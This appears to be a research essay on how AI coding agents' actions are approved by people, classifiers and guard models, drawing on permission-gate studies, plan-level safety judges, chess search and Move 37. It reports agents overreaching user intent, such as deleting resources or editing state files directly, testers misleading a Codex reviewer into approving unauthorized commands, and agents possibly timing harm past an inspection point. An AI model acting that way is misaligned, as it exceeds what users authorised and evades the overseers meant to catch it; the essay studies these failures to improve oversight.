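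An independent test gave much worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. The agent made 253 changes in response, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went too far. The classifier didn't review 93 of the changes because they were edits to files inside the project, which the second tier lets through. Among the 160 it did review, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose the requests to be hard.

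Unreviewed file edits are a weak point for step-by-step approval generally. When the usual command-line tool for cleaning up old resources wasn't available, agents edited state files directly. An edit like that may do no damage until another program reads the file and acts on it, so an easy reversal helps only if somebody makes it before then.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions of ordinary use from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on how risky the work was.

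### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main argument for changing the default rests on an experiment in which a research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on a coding task in a special environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

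| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who get through fifty prompts in one session may also be the ones who click through prompts fastest.

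The developer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe, and noted that auto mode still let 11% through. The figures come from the vendor and supported a change it wanted to make, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Even so, the gap is so large that it's hard to believe these problems explain all of it, at least for commands like the ones in the study.

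The experiment counted only plainly dangerous commands, which no later step could make sensible. A reviewer could therefore get every answer right without thinking about what the agent would do next, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. To find out whether reviewers considered the agent's plan when judging the build directory deletion, the researchers would have had to show the same deletion twice, once from an agent about to rebuild and once from an agent about to stop, and count how often each reviewer told them apart.

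People do much better when they have more information. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each request was in plain language and gave the recipient or the amount of money where that mattered. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions, and participants reviewed the other ten, including all seven that overreached. That group blocked 53.9%, so fewer prompts alone didn't make people more careful, although fatigue has little time to set in during a session of about eleven minutes.

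Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, come closer to the question of plans, although their study looks backwards. In one of their scenarios the user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Several steps later the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which it has built from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers made twelve decisions each, using one of four kinds of prompt:

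| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The drop from the first row to the third is more convincing, but the people with more information took about twice as long per decision. A user facing the sixtieth prompt of the day is unlikely to spend 38 seconds on it.

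All the extra facts in that experiment came from a record the agent couldn't alter. For a rebuild that hasn't happened yet, the agent's own statement is often the only evidence, and auto mode discards it.

### What the Codex reviewer receives

OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally works inside a *sandbox*, an enforced boundary that lets it edit files in its workspace and run local commands but keeps it off the network and out of the rest of the machine. To do anything outside, it has to ask. In the mode called Auto-review, a second Codex agent answers in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what that reviewer gets:

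| | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible explanations | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Results of earlier commands | No | Relevant ones |
| Further checks | Git status before work is discarded | Can run read-only checks, but rarely does |

The agent can also justify a request to the reviewer. In *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, a note attached to a change in the Codex code, Cunningham confirms that the agent's written justification stays in the record that the reviewer (called "guardian" in the code) receives. So this reviewer can learn that a deletion is the first half of a rebuild, and it can read a dry run. A bad argument can also persuade it to approve a command it shouldn't. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report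 that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands the user hadn't authorized. They add that it isn't meant to protect against a model that hides its intentions.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures don't settle which design is better. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of requests on the company's internal traffic, which measures convenience. It caught 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour, while Claude Code's classifier caught about 83% of Anthropic's 52 real cases, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. A fair comparison would give one reviewer the same requests with and without the agent's justification, and would include enough legitimate deletions to show what the justification contributes.

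In Codex the question would seldom arise for a build folder, because the folder normally sits in the workspace, where Codex can delete it without asking. The agent alone then decides whether to rebuild it. In one sample of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and so got no review. The reviewer considered the other 720 and refused seven.

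## Tests that judge steps singly and as part of a plan

Researchers can test whether seeing the plan helps a judge by having it assess the same actions with and without the plan. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this for household robots in *PlanGuard*. PlanGuard is a small model that receives a picture of a room, an instruction and the robot's full list of intended steps, and labels the list safe or unsafe before the robot moves. The paper's main example is a robot that turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. In a kitchen where the burner is off, neither step looks alarming on its own, but together they could start a fire.

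### The same plans judged both ways

For the comparison, the researchers assembled 50 neutral tasks, each with a safe plan and an unsafe plan for the same picture and instruction. Every step of the unsafe plan looks safe by itself. OpenAI models generated the candidates, and experts kept the valid and challenging ones.

In the stepwise version, the judge checked each step separately against the picture, and a plan counted as unsafe if the judge flagged any step. In the other version, the judge received the whole plan at once. The researchers tested EMBGuard-2B, an earlier detector designed to judge single steps, and two sizes of PlanGuard.

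| Judge | Method | Accuracy | F1 | Unsafe plans caught (of 50) | Safe plans flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBGuard-2B | Step by step | 49% | 55.65% | 32 | 33 |
| EMBGuard-2B | Whole plan | 55% | 54.55% | 27 | 22 |
| PlanGuard-0.8B | Step by step | 58% | 59.62% | 31 | 23 |
| PlanGuard-0.8B | Whole plan | 60% | 66.10% | 39 | 29 |
| PlanGuard-2B | Step by step | 56% | 57.69% | 30 | 24 |
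| PlanGuard-2B | Whole plan | 67% | 72.73% | 44 | 27 |

F1 combines the share of unsafe plans a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are justified. The paper gives only accuracy and F1, but we can use them to work out how many errors a judge made and how many unsafe plans it caught. If a judge catches $c$ unsafe plans and makes $e$ errors in total, then $F_1 = 2c/(2c+e)$. PlanGuard-2B made 33 errors on whole plans, so its F1 of 72.73% means it caught 44 unsafe plans.

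Given the whole plan, PlanGuard-2B caught 14 more unsafe plans, too many to attribute to chance. But it also flagged three more safe ones, for a total of more than half. So all of the improvement came from spotting harm spread over harmless-looking steps. The researchers designed the test to measure this, and it provides little evidence about the opposite problem, where a deletion looks harmful but the rest of the plan justifies it.

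A judge working step by step also saw only the picture taken before the robot started, so when it considered the napkins, the burner in its picture was still off. An approver watching a real kitchen would see the lit burner and might well object to the napkins without having seen any plan. The test therefore mixes the effect of not knowing the plan with the effect of not knowing the current state of the room. Separating them would have required a third version, with a new picture after every step.

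Training is another confound. PlanGuard was trained on complete plans, so single steps are unlike its training data, while EMBGuard was trained on single steps and gained little from seeing the rest of the plan. Flagging a plan whenever any one step is flagged also raises the rate of false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless step in ten will flag about 41% of harmless five-step plans ($1 - 0.9^5$), if its errors are independent.

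On the paper's main test of 1,992 plans, PlanGuard-2B reached 87.15% accuracy, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 79.77%. The published comparison between judging steps singly and judging them as part of a plan doesn't include GPT-5.5 or any other large general model, so it doesn't measure how much such models would gain from seeing the plan.

### Judging a step by what came before it

Most tools that check an agent's actions as it runs aren't given a list of its later steps. StepGuard (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges a proposed action from the user's request, the available tools, and the earlier actions with their results. For the broken build, it would get the request, the compiler's error message and the deletion command. The error message could suggest that a clean rebuild is a sensible next step, but nothing in the record would show whether this agent will do one.

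The researchers generated groups of four simulated runs to teach the guard that the same action can be fine in one context and wrong in another. The first run contains a chosen unsafe step. The next two keep everything before that step but change what follows. In one, the agent declines the risky action, and in the other, it notices the risk and finds a safe way to continue. The fourth is an ordinary task that uses the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat the tools themselves as suspicious.

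After its first round of training, StepGuard wrongly flagged 30.7% of safe examples and missed 8.9% of unsafe ones. A second round gave more weight to whichever kind of example StepGuard was getting wrong more often at the time. False alarms fell to 21.6%, but missed unsafe examples rose to 13.6%.

Agents guarded by StepGuard completed 90.7% of the ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office-type tasks, while 1.2% of the planted attacks succeeded. If the 21.6% false-alarm rate from the first test applied to every step, only about 9% of ten-step tasks would run without an interruption ($0.784^{10}$), so the safe examples in that test are presumably much harder to judge than everyday steps. On AgentHarm, which includes openly harmful requests, the guard cut the score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of benign tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

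### Deciding when to interrupt

A guard can be right about a run and still interrupt it at the wrong moment. An agent preparing an authorised report has to read personal data first, and a guard that objects to the reading blocks a legitimate task. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a guard on the timing as well. In each unsafe run, a language model marked three steps:

- the *signal*, the first step at which the risk is visible from the record so far;
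- the *boundary*, the step that violates the rules;
- the *last preventable step*, the latest point at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm.

At each step the guard can let the agent continue, ask for clarification, or stop it. Its training score depends on where the step falls:

| Position of the step | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or anywhere in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
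| From the signal until the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, with harm still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Whoever places the last mark needs to know how the run continued, but the guard gets only the record up to the current step. Marks placed with this hindsight are a good way to teach the guard to anticipate harm when the early record contains clues. The build directory is a harder case. If the only thing wrong with a run is that the agent deletes the directory and never rebuilds it, the deletion is the signal, the boundary and the last preventable step. The record up to that point can be identical to that of an agent that does rebuild.

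If a fraction $p$ of such agents rebuild, letting the deletion through scores $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, and stopping it scores $1 - 2p$. Without reweighting the examples, the guard does best by letting the deletion through whenever $p$ is above 0.5. Training gives extra weight to the rarer steps that call for intervention, which would raise this threshold. The earlier threshold of 0.6 came from the size of the two possible losses, which this scoring doesn't include. Asking scores −1 whether or not the agent rebuilds, although most users would want the guard to ask here.

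Gu and colleagues tested guards on 4,033 recorded runs from five collections. The table gives the two kinds of error for some of them.

| Guard | Unsafe runs not interrupted in time | Safe runs interrupted at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe-8B | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepSafe-4B | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
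| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |

AgentDoG and ShieldAgent miss the fewest harms because they interrupt most runs, including most safe ones. Even the lowest false-alarm rate here, 11.5% of safe runs, would annoy people who use an agent all day. These rates count whole runs, so they aren't comparable with the 0.4% of individual calls that Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked.

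On unsafe runs with at least one agent action before the last preventable step, StepSafe-4B first interrupted at that step in 29.7% of cases, one step earlier in 29.4%, and two or more steps earlier in 19.5%, and it missed the rest.

The same study comes close to the paired experiment that was missing from the research on permission prompts. The researchers matched 327 unsafe runs with safe runs of the same task. The untrained base model judged both runs correctly in 36.4% of pairs and flagged both in 55.0%, while StepSafe-4B judged both correctly in 75.5% and flagged both in 16.5%. Part of the gain came from rules the guard wrote during training to explain why its recurring false alarms were mistaken. The researchers kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of those alarms and none of the real violations they checked it against. But the agent acted differently in the two runs of each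 pair, so the result doesn't show that a guard could tell apart two identical deletions followed by different steps.

### Acting only when every plausible situation is safe

An approver who can't settle on one account of the situation could consider several. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) does this with a control layer between an agent and the systems it acts on. The layer lists the plausible situations, which the paper calls worlds, and allows an action only if the action is safe in all of them. Otherwise, it looks for a check that takes little effort and would rule out the situations in which the action is unsafe. If no check is worth making, it waits, passes the decision to someone else or gives up.

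In the paper's worked example, an agent remembers that a folder holds disposable output and proposes to delete it. The folder may still hold disposable output, or it may since have become a link to shared results. The available evidence fits both possibilities, so the layer blocks the deletion and checks whether the path is a link and who owns it. In the test-copy incident, a similar check on the 614 junctions would have stopped the cleanup script.

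The layer scores how badly each situation fits the evidence and lists those below a cut-off as plausible. It sets the cut-off using past cases where the truth is known, so that the true situation stays on the list with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. An approved action is safe in every situation on the list, so it can be unsafe only if the true one is missing, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. If there is also a probability $\beta$ that nobody thought of the true situation, the bound becomes $\alpha + \beta$.

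Akewar and Ranjan tested the rule in a small simulation with $\alpha$ = 5% and three to six possible situations per task:

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible situation | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| One random check, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

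Without the checks, the rule prevents more than half of the tasks from being completed. With them, it prevents almost none, but the simulated checks always returned the right answer, and real checks won't always do so. When the researchers left the true situation off the list in about 10% of tasks, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%.

The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. If an agent takes 20 such actions and each has an independent 2.6% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 41%.

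The rule also does not weigh benefits against risks. If "the agent never rebuilds" counts as a plausible situation, SafeCommit blocks deleting the build folder even when the agent completes the rebuild nine times in ten. The situations in the paper are facts about the present, such as who owns a folder. An approver can look those up, but cannot look up what an agent will do in ten minutes. In such a case, moving the folder somewhere it can be restored from is probably better than deleting it, as the paper suggests for its own example.

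### People reviewing plans

These detectors are all models, and there is less evidence on people. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but that figure doesn't show whether they reject the right ones. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, measured this more directly. They gave 248 participants an assistant that wrote plans for everyday tasks and then carried them out in a simulation. The six tasks included repaying a credit card debt, booking a flight and setting an alarm, and three of them came with a flawed plan. Some participants could edit the plan before it ran, and others had to accept it. Separately, some could approve or correct each action, while for others the assistant acted without their involvement.

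The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. An answer counted as well calibrated if the participant trusted a plan that had received the experts' top rating or distrusted one that hadn't.

Participants who got involved could repair flawed plans and fix mistakes during execution, which improved the results. But involvement didn't make their trust better calibrated. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the assistant when it was wrong. Involvement was also mentally demanding and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

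This is discouraging for anyone hoping that a written plan will make approval reliable, but it isn't conclusive. The study compared editing a plan with accepting one, and no group worked without a plan. The assistant also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. A current model would write better plans for tasks like these, so trusting them would be right more often, but the remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

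### Whether agents keep to their plans

A reviewer who approves a step because of the plan is relying on the agent to follow that plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this. Each agent wrote a plan, then worked in the usual loop of choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing the next, with the plan available throughout. A program checked whether the agent carried out every declared step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

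The table gives the share of runs that kept to the plan, as a range across three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B.

| Tasks | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 21.5–27.4% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 28.2–44.6% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12.1–25.4% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% |
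| Using websites (WebArena) | 42.2–67.9% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% |

Longer plans fared worse almost everywhere. For plans of more than ten steps on the bug-fixing tasks, none of the models managed even 4%.

These figures shouldn't be read as estimates of $p$, the chance that an agent finishes its rebuild. The program marks a run as failed if the agent skips any step, even one that turned out to be unnecessary, but rebuilding the directory takes only one particular later step. An agent that changes its plan after an unexpected error may be doing the right thing. The three models are also fairly small, and a stronger one might stray less.

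Even deciding whether an agent followed its plan is difficult. Two people who checked 100 of the household runs agreed only modestly, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34.

A plan's rating was also a poor predictor of the agent's success. On the household tasks, a language model rated the DeepSeek agent's plans at 2.84 out of 3 on average, but the agent completed 48% of the tasks. Where the researchers compared ratings with success task by task, the correlation never exceeded 0.18. This fits the finding that plausible plans mislead people, although here they misled a language model.

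Oota and colleagues also tried having a program control the order of work instead of leaving it to the agent. One of their programs has the model write a complete plan, then gives it the steps one by one with no chance to replan. An approver then knows the order of the steps but cannot be sure the agent will reach the last one. On the household tasks, the agents completed every step of such a plan in 54.0% to 72.9% of cases before using up their allowed actions.

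## Temporary losses in chess and Go

Programmers had to decide how to score half-finished plans long before anyone had to approve an AI agent's actions. Chess players often give something up to win something better a few moves later, and scoring each move by its immediate result undervalues these moves.

The simplest way to score a chess position is to count *material*, the total value of the pieces each side still has. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put the usual values at about 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight, and 1 for a pawn. Consider two moves:

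- A rook captures a knight that another piece protects. The opponent then captures the rook.
- A knight gives check, and the opponent's only legal reply is to capture it with the piece that was shielding the queen. The player then takes the queen, and nothing can recapture.

The table shows the player's gain or loss in material so far, if the player has no other capture to make after losing the rook.

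| Counted after | Rook takes protected knight | Knight given up for the queen |
|---|---|---|
| The player's move | +3 | 0 |
| The opponent's reply | −2 | −3 |
| The player's next move | −2 | +6 |

A judge who counts material right after the player's move prefers the rook capture, which eventually loses material, to the knight check, which wins a queen. Counting after the opponent's reply corrects the rook capture's score but makes the knight check look worse than before, just as a project looks worse right after its build directory is deleted. Both scores are right only after the player's next move, and a longer combination would require an even later count.

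In the formula for the value of a step, the material count stands in for $V(s')$, the value of the situation the step leads to. With an exact $V$, looking one move ahead would be enough. Shannon noted that the matchstick game Nim has an exact formula, and that engineers had already built a machine that used it to play perfectly. Chess has no known formula, and playing out every line to the end would take about 10<sup>120</sup> variations. Chess programs therefore rely on rough counts, which he said apply only in "relatively quiescent positions", where no exchange is under way. Halfway through an exchange of queens, the count puts one side a queen ahead, even though the opponent is about to recapture.

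### Searching until the captures are over

A chess program picks a move by examining each legal move, then each possible reply, and so on, assuming both sides choose what is best for themselves. Positions typically allow about 30 moves, so the search has to stop before the game ends. If it always stops at the same depth, it will often stop in the middle of an exchange.

*Quiescence search* avoids this by letting the position decide when to stop:

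1. The program searches all moves to a fixed depth.
2. It tests whether the position there is settled. Shannon's crude test called a position unsettled if a cheaper piece attacked a more valuable one, if a piece had more attackers than defenders, or if certain checks were possible.
3. From an unsettled position it goes on searching, usually through captures only, until nothing is left to capture.
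4. It then counts the material.

In 1953, Alan Turing similarly stressed the importance of evaluating only "dead positions," which have no captures outstanding. Most chess programs came to work this way, according to *The historical development of computer chess and its impact on artificial intelligence*.

With quiescence search, even a program that looks only one move ahead gets both examples right. After the rook's capture, the rook is under attack, so the search continues to the recapture and scores the move −2. After the knight check, the search follows the forced capture of the knight and the loss of the opponent's queen, and scores the move +6. If the opponent could ignore the knight, the score would be lower, because a sensible opponent would not give up a queen to win a knight.

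Shannon also wanted programs to examine only promising moves, but he warned against discarding moves that "merely look bad at first sight". Moving a piece to a square where the opponent can take it is often strong, because taking it may be a mistake.

### The horizon effect

Quiescence search depends on an accurate test of whether a position is settled. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) introduced the term *horizon effect* for the errors a program makes when it stops searching at an artificial point and treats whatever lies beyond it as nonexistent. Berliner described several examples in his doctoral thesis. Search depth is measured in *ply*, where one ply is one player's turn.

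The best-known example, from Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, concerns a White bishop that is about to be lost. A Black pawn attacks it, and if it retreats, another pawn will advance and trap it. As ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* puts it, any human player can tell at once that the bishop is doomed. A program that searches three ply goes wrong as follows:

1. It tries retreating the bishop. Black's pawn advances, White makes any move, and the quiescence search finds that Black can now capture the bishop.
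2. It then tries pushing a White pawn to attack a Black knight. Black captures the pawn, and White retreats the bishop. That makes three ply, so the main search ends.
3. The quiescence search tries only captures, and no capture wins the bishop. The pawn advance that would trap it is not a capture, so the program never considers it.
4. The program concludes that giving up a pawn has saved the bishop.

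One move later the threat is still there, and the program looks for something else to give up, such as a rook for a bishop. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

The effect can also make a program overrate a gain. In another of his positions, White would like a knight on a strong central square, but a Black pawn can drive it away. A program searching five ply finds a line that exchanges pawns and rooks in four ply and puts the knight on the square with the fifth. The search ends before the pawn can attack the knight, so the knight appears to be there permanently. The program therefore commits itself to the pawn exchange and gains nothing from it.

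When these programs choose the line that looks best at a fixed moment, they will sometimes choose one that looks best only because the bad part comes just afterwards, though no one designed them to hide bad consequences. An approver who always inspects an agent's work at the same point, and rewards whatever looks good then, could likewise encourage the agent to choose actions whose bad consequences come after the inspection.

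Berliner concluded that searching further was not an adequate solution. Some programs extended their chosen line by two ply to check that its advantage lasted, which catches a threat that takes one move but not one that takes two. His thesis includes a winning combination, played by a former world champion, that begins by giving up a queen and ends in checkmate 19 ply later. Without shortcuts, a program that considers ten moves at each turn would have to examine 100,000 lines to search five ply, about the limit in 1974, and 10<sup>19</sup> to search 19.

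### When an approver should judge

An approver can choose when to judge as well as what to look at. In the build directory example, the approver can judge the agent's work much better after the compiler finishes than right after the deletion. Database transactions already work this way, deferring the decision until the commit.

A chess program plays out captures in memory, so it can follow an exchange to the end and still decide against it. An approver can do the same only if the agent can work on a copy or in a transaction. An ordinary deletion has to happen before the approver can see how the later steps turn out.

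Many tasks also have no quiet point before the harm. When an agent leaks a customer's details through a web address, the harm is complete as soon as the request goes out. A judge who waited for AWS Cost Explorer to come back would have found a working system and missed the 13-hour outage. Counting the pieces at the end works in chess because being without a queen for one move does no harm if the player wins one back.

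A chess program that scores a sacrifice also chooses the moves that follow, so it can reasonably assume that it will finish the combination. An approver who judges an action by someone else's agent in the same way assumes that the agent will take the best next steps, but it may not.

The approver's test for whether a situation is settled can also miss things, as a quiescence search does when it considers only captures, or `git status` does when it leaves out ignored files.

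### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround more territory than the opponent. Go has no piece values to add up, and the value of an early stone may not be clear until a hundred moves later. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where conventional teaching held that such a stone gave the opponent too much territory along the side.

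According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make the move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses the move as a prominent example of something a machine knew and people didn't.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use Move 37 in *MONA* to explain what their method might give up. MONA trains an agent on an overseer's approval of each step, so the agent learns only strategies that the overseer can recognise as good. The researchers write that the move at first looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. In their view, no human overseer could have predicted how much it would help. They accept that MONA would miss some excellent strategies like this one,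 because it would also miss harmful ones that nobody understands. Winning is a perfectly specified reward in Go, so an incomprehensible move that wins is a good move. But in most real tasks, a high score for an incomprehensible strategy could also mean that the score is wrong.

Daniel Filan disputed the example on his AI safety podcast, AXRP, when he interviewed David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played the move. Filan said that in the video of the match, Lee came back, thought hard about the move and showed no sign of finding it foolish. The commentators called it unusual but seemed to grasp the idea after seeing it. Modern Go programs rate it as the correct move, though they don't rate all of AlphaGo's strange moves that way.

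His better examples of moves that people misjudged come from the opening, where programs overturned much accepted theory. A player sees an obvious refutation to one of these moves, but the program has an unexpected answer. After this happens two or three times, the player realises that the original move was better than it looked. Looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to see this, in a game that typically lasts about 200.

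On this account, I think "blunder" is too strong, but the narrower claim still holds. Filan himself said the experts didn't understand why Move 37 was the best move and remained somewhat sceptical. They also knew AlphaGo had won the first game, and a strange move by a player who has just beaten Lee Sedol gets more respect than the same move by an unknown amateur.

How highly an approver must rate a move depends on what the approval is for. An approver who only decides whether to allow a move needs to think that it isn't a disaster, and the experts watching AlphaGo's Move 37 in 2016 would probably have allowed it. If the approver's scores train the agent, the move has to score higher than the agent's usual moves for training to make it more common. Suppose an expert gives the normal moves in that position 7 out of 10 and gives Move 37 a cautious 6. The agent nearly always plays the normal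 moves, so its average score is about 7 and the advantage of Move 37 is about −1. Training would then make the move rarer. Even an expert who would give it a 9 would first have to see it, and an agent that started out playing like a human would try it about once in 10,000 such positions.

Lindner replied that a team of experts could debate a move before scoring it, and that people are much better at evaluating ideas than at coming up with them. He expects approval to produce agents well above human level, though they would still miss some exceptionally good Go moves.

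### Teaching grandmasters new moves

If approvers can learn to recognise a strong program's ideas, less is lost by relying on their approval. The most direct evidence comes from chess, in a study of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. In the 2023 version of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for patterns that distinguished the lines it preferred from those it rejected. They kept patterns that were absent from human games and that another program could learn from.

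Four grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated the patterns, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts of puzzles where the player chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
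| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters had also just learned that the answers tended to be surprising, which would help anyone guess. In the final round, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. If their job had been to approve AlphaZero's moves, they might have rejected those moves too, even after the lessons.

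The grandmasters' comments on AlphaZero's calculations are more encouraging. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn would chase it away, which seems to waste time, while a grandmaster moved it straight to its final square. After reading the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" because the pawn's advance weakened Black's position.

In one line from that position, White later gives up a queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of 3 by Shannon's values. Schut and colleagues judge that White is better afterwards, but would be lost if Black's pawn hadn't moved. A judge who waited until those exchanges were over would still get the move wrong by counting only material.

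Another grandmaster didn't learn the pattern being taught, which involved accepting a shortage of material in return for space. In one of the final puzzles, this player rejected AlphaZero's move because of a single reply, a rook move that seemed to keep Black's extra material safe. AlphaZero calculated past that reply, evaluated the rook as badly placed, and kept advancing the pawn. Filan described something similar in Go openings, where the obvious refutation of a move fails.

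*Computers and chess masters* reports that the quality of Go players' decisions was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program of AlphaGo's type appeared. Decision quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players gaining most. The paper also describes a natural experiment in which Korean players who had no access to such programs during military service didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. Some of the improvement could be memorised openings, but *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites research that found better moves as well as a marked increase in new opening ideas between 2018 and 2021.

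These players learned from programs that had already proved themselves by winning. The studies measured the moves the players chose, not whether they could recognise a good move from a program stronger than any they had studied. Filan proposed an experiment that would come closer to testing approval. Researchers would train a Go program using only the judgement of a decent amateur, or of an online program of similar strength, perhaps with some look-ahead, and measure how far it surpassed its approver. Lindner called it a great proposal but said DeepMind probably shouldn't be the one to spend $500 million on it.

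## Professor Procrastinate: judging a step by what the agent will do or could do

A chess program that gives up a queen can be relied on to play the rest of the combination. People often can't count on themselves to follow through, and moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s about how much that should affect what people do. The best-known version of their standard example comes from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and is able to do it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it.

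| What happens | Rank | Value |
|---|---|---|
| He accepts and writes the review | Best | 10 |
| He declines, and somebody less suitable writes it | Second | 2 |
| He accepts and never writes it | Worst | −10 |

The values are the invented ones from the build directory, for finishing the rebuild, leaving the folder alone, and deleting it without rebuilding.

*Actualism* judges a step by what the agent would actually do after it, so the professor ought to decline. *Possibilism* judges it by the best the agent could do after it, so he ought to accept. In the formula for the value of a step, an actualist calculates $V$ for the professor's own policy, which makes accepting worth −10. A possibilist calculates $V$ for the best policy open to the professor, which makes accepting worth 10.

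Both sides agree that he can write the review but won't. If an illness were going to prevent him from writing it, both would tell him to decline.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the example to a 1978 essay by Holly Goldman, who later published as Holly Smith. The entry describes a professor whose comments on a graduate student's paper would get the student a first-rate job if the professor wrote them.

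### The argument for counting one's own failings

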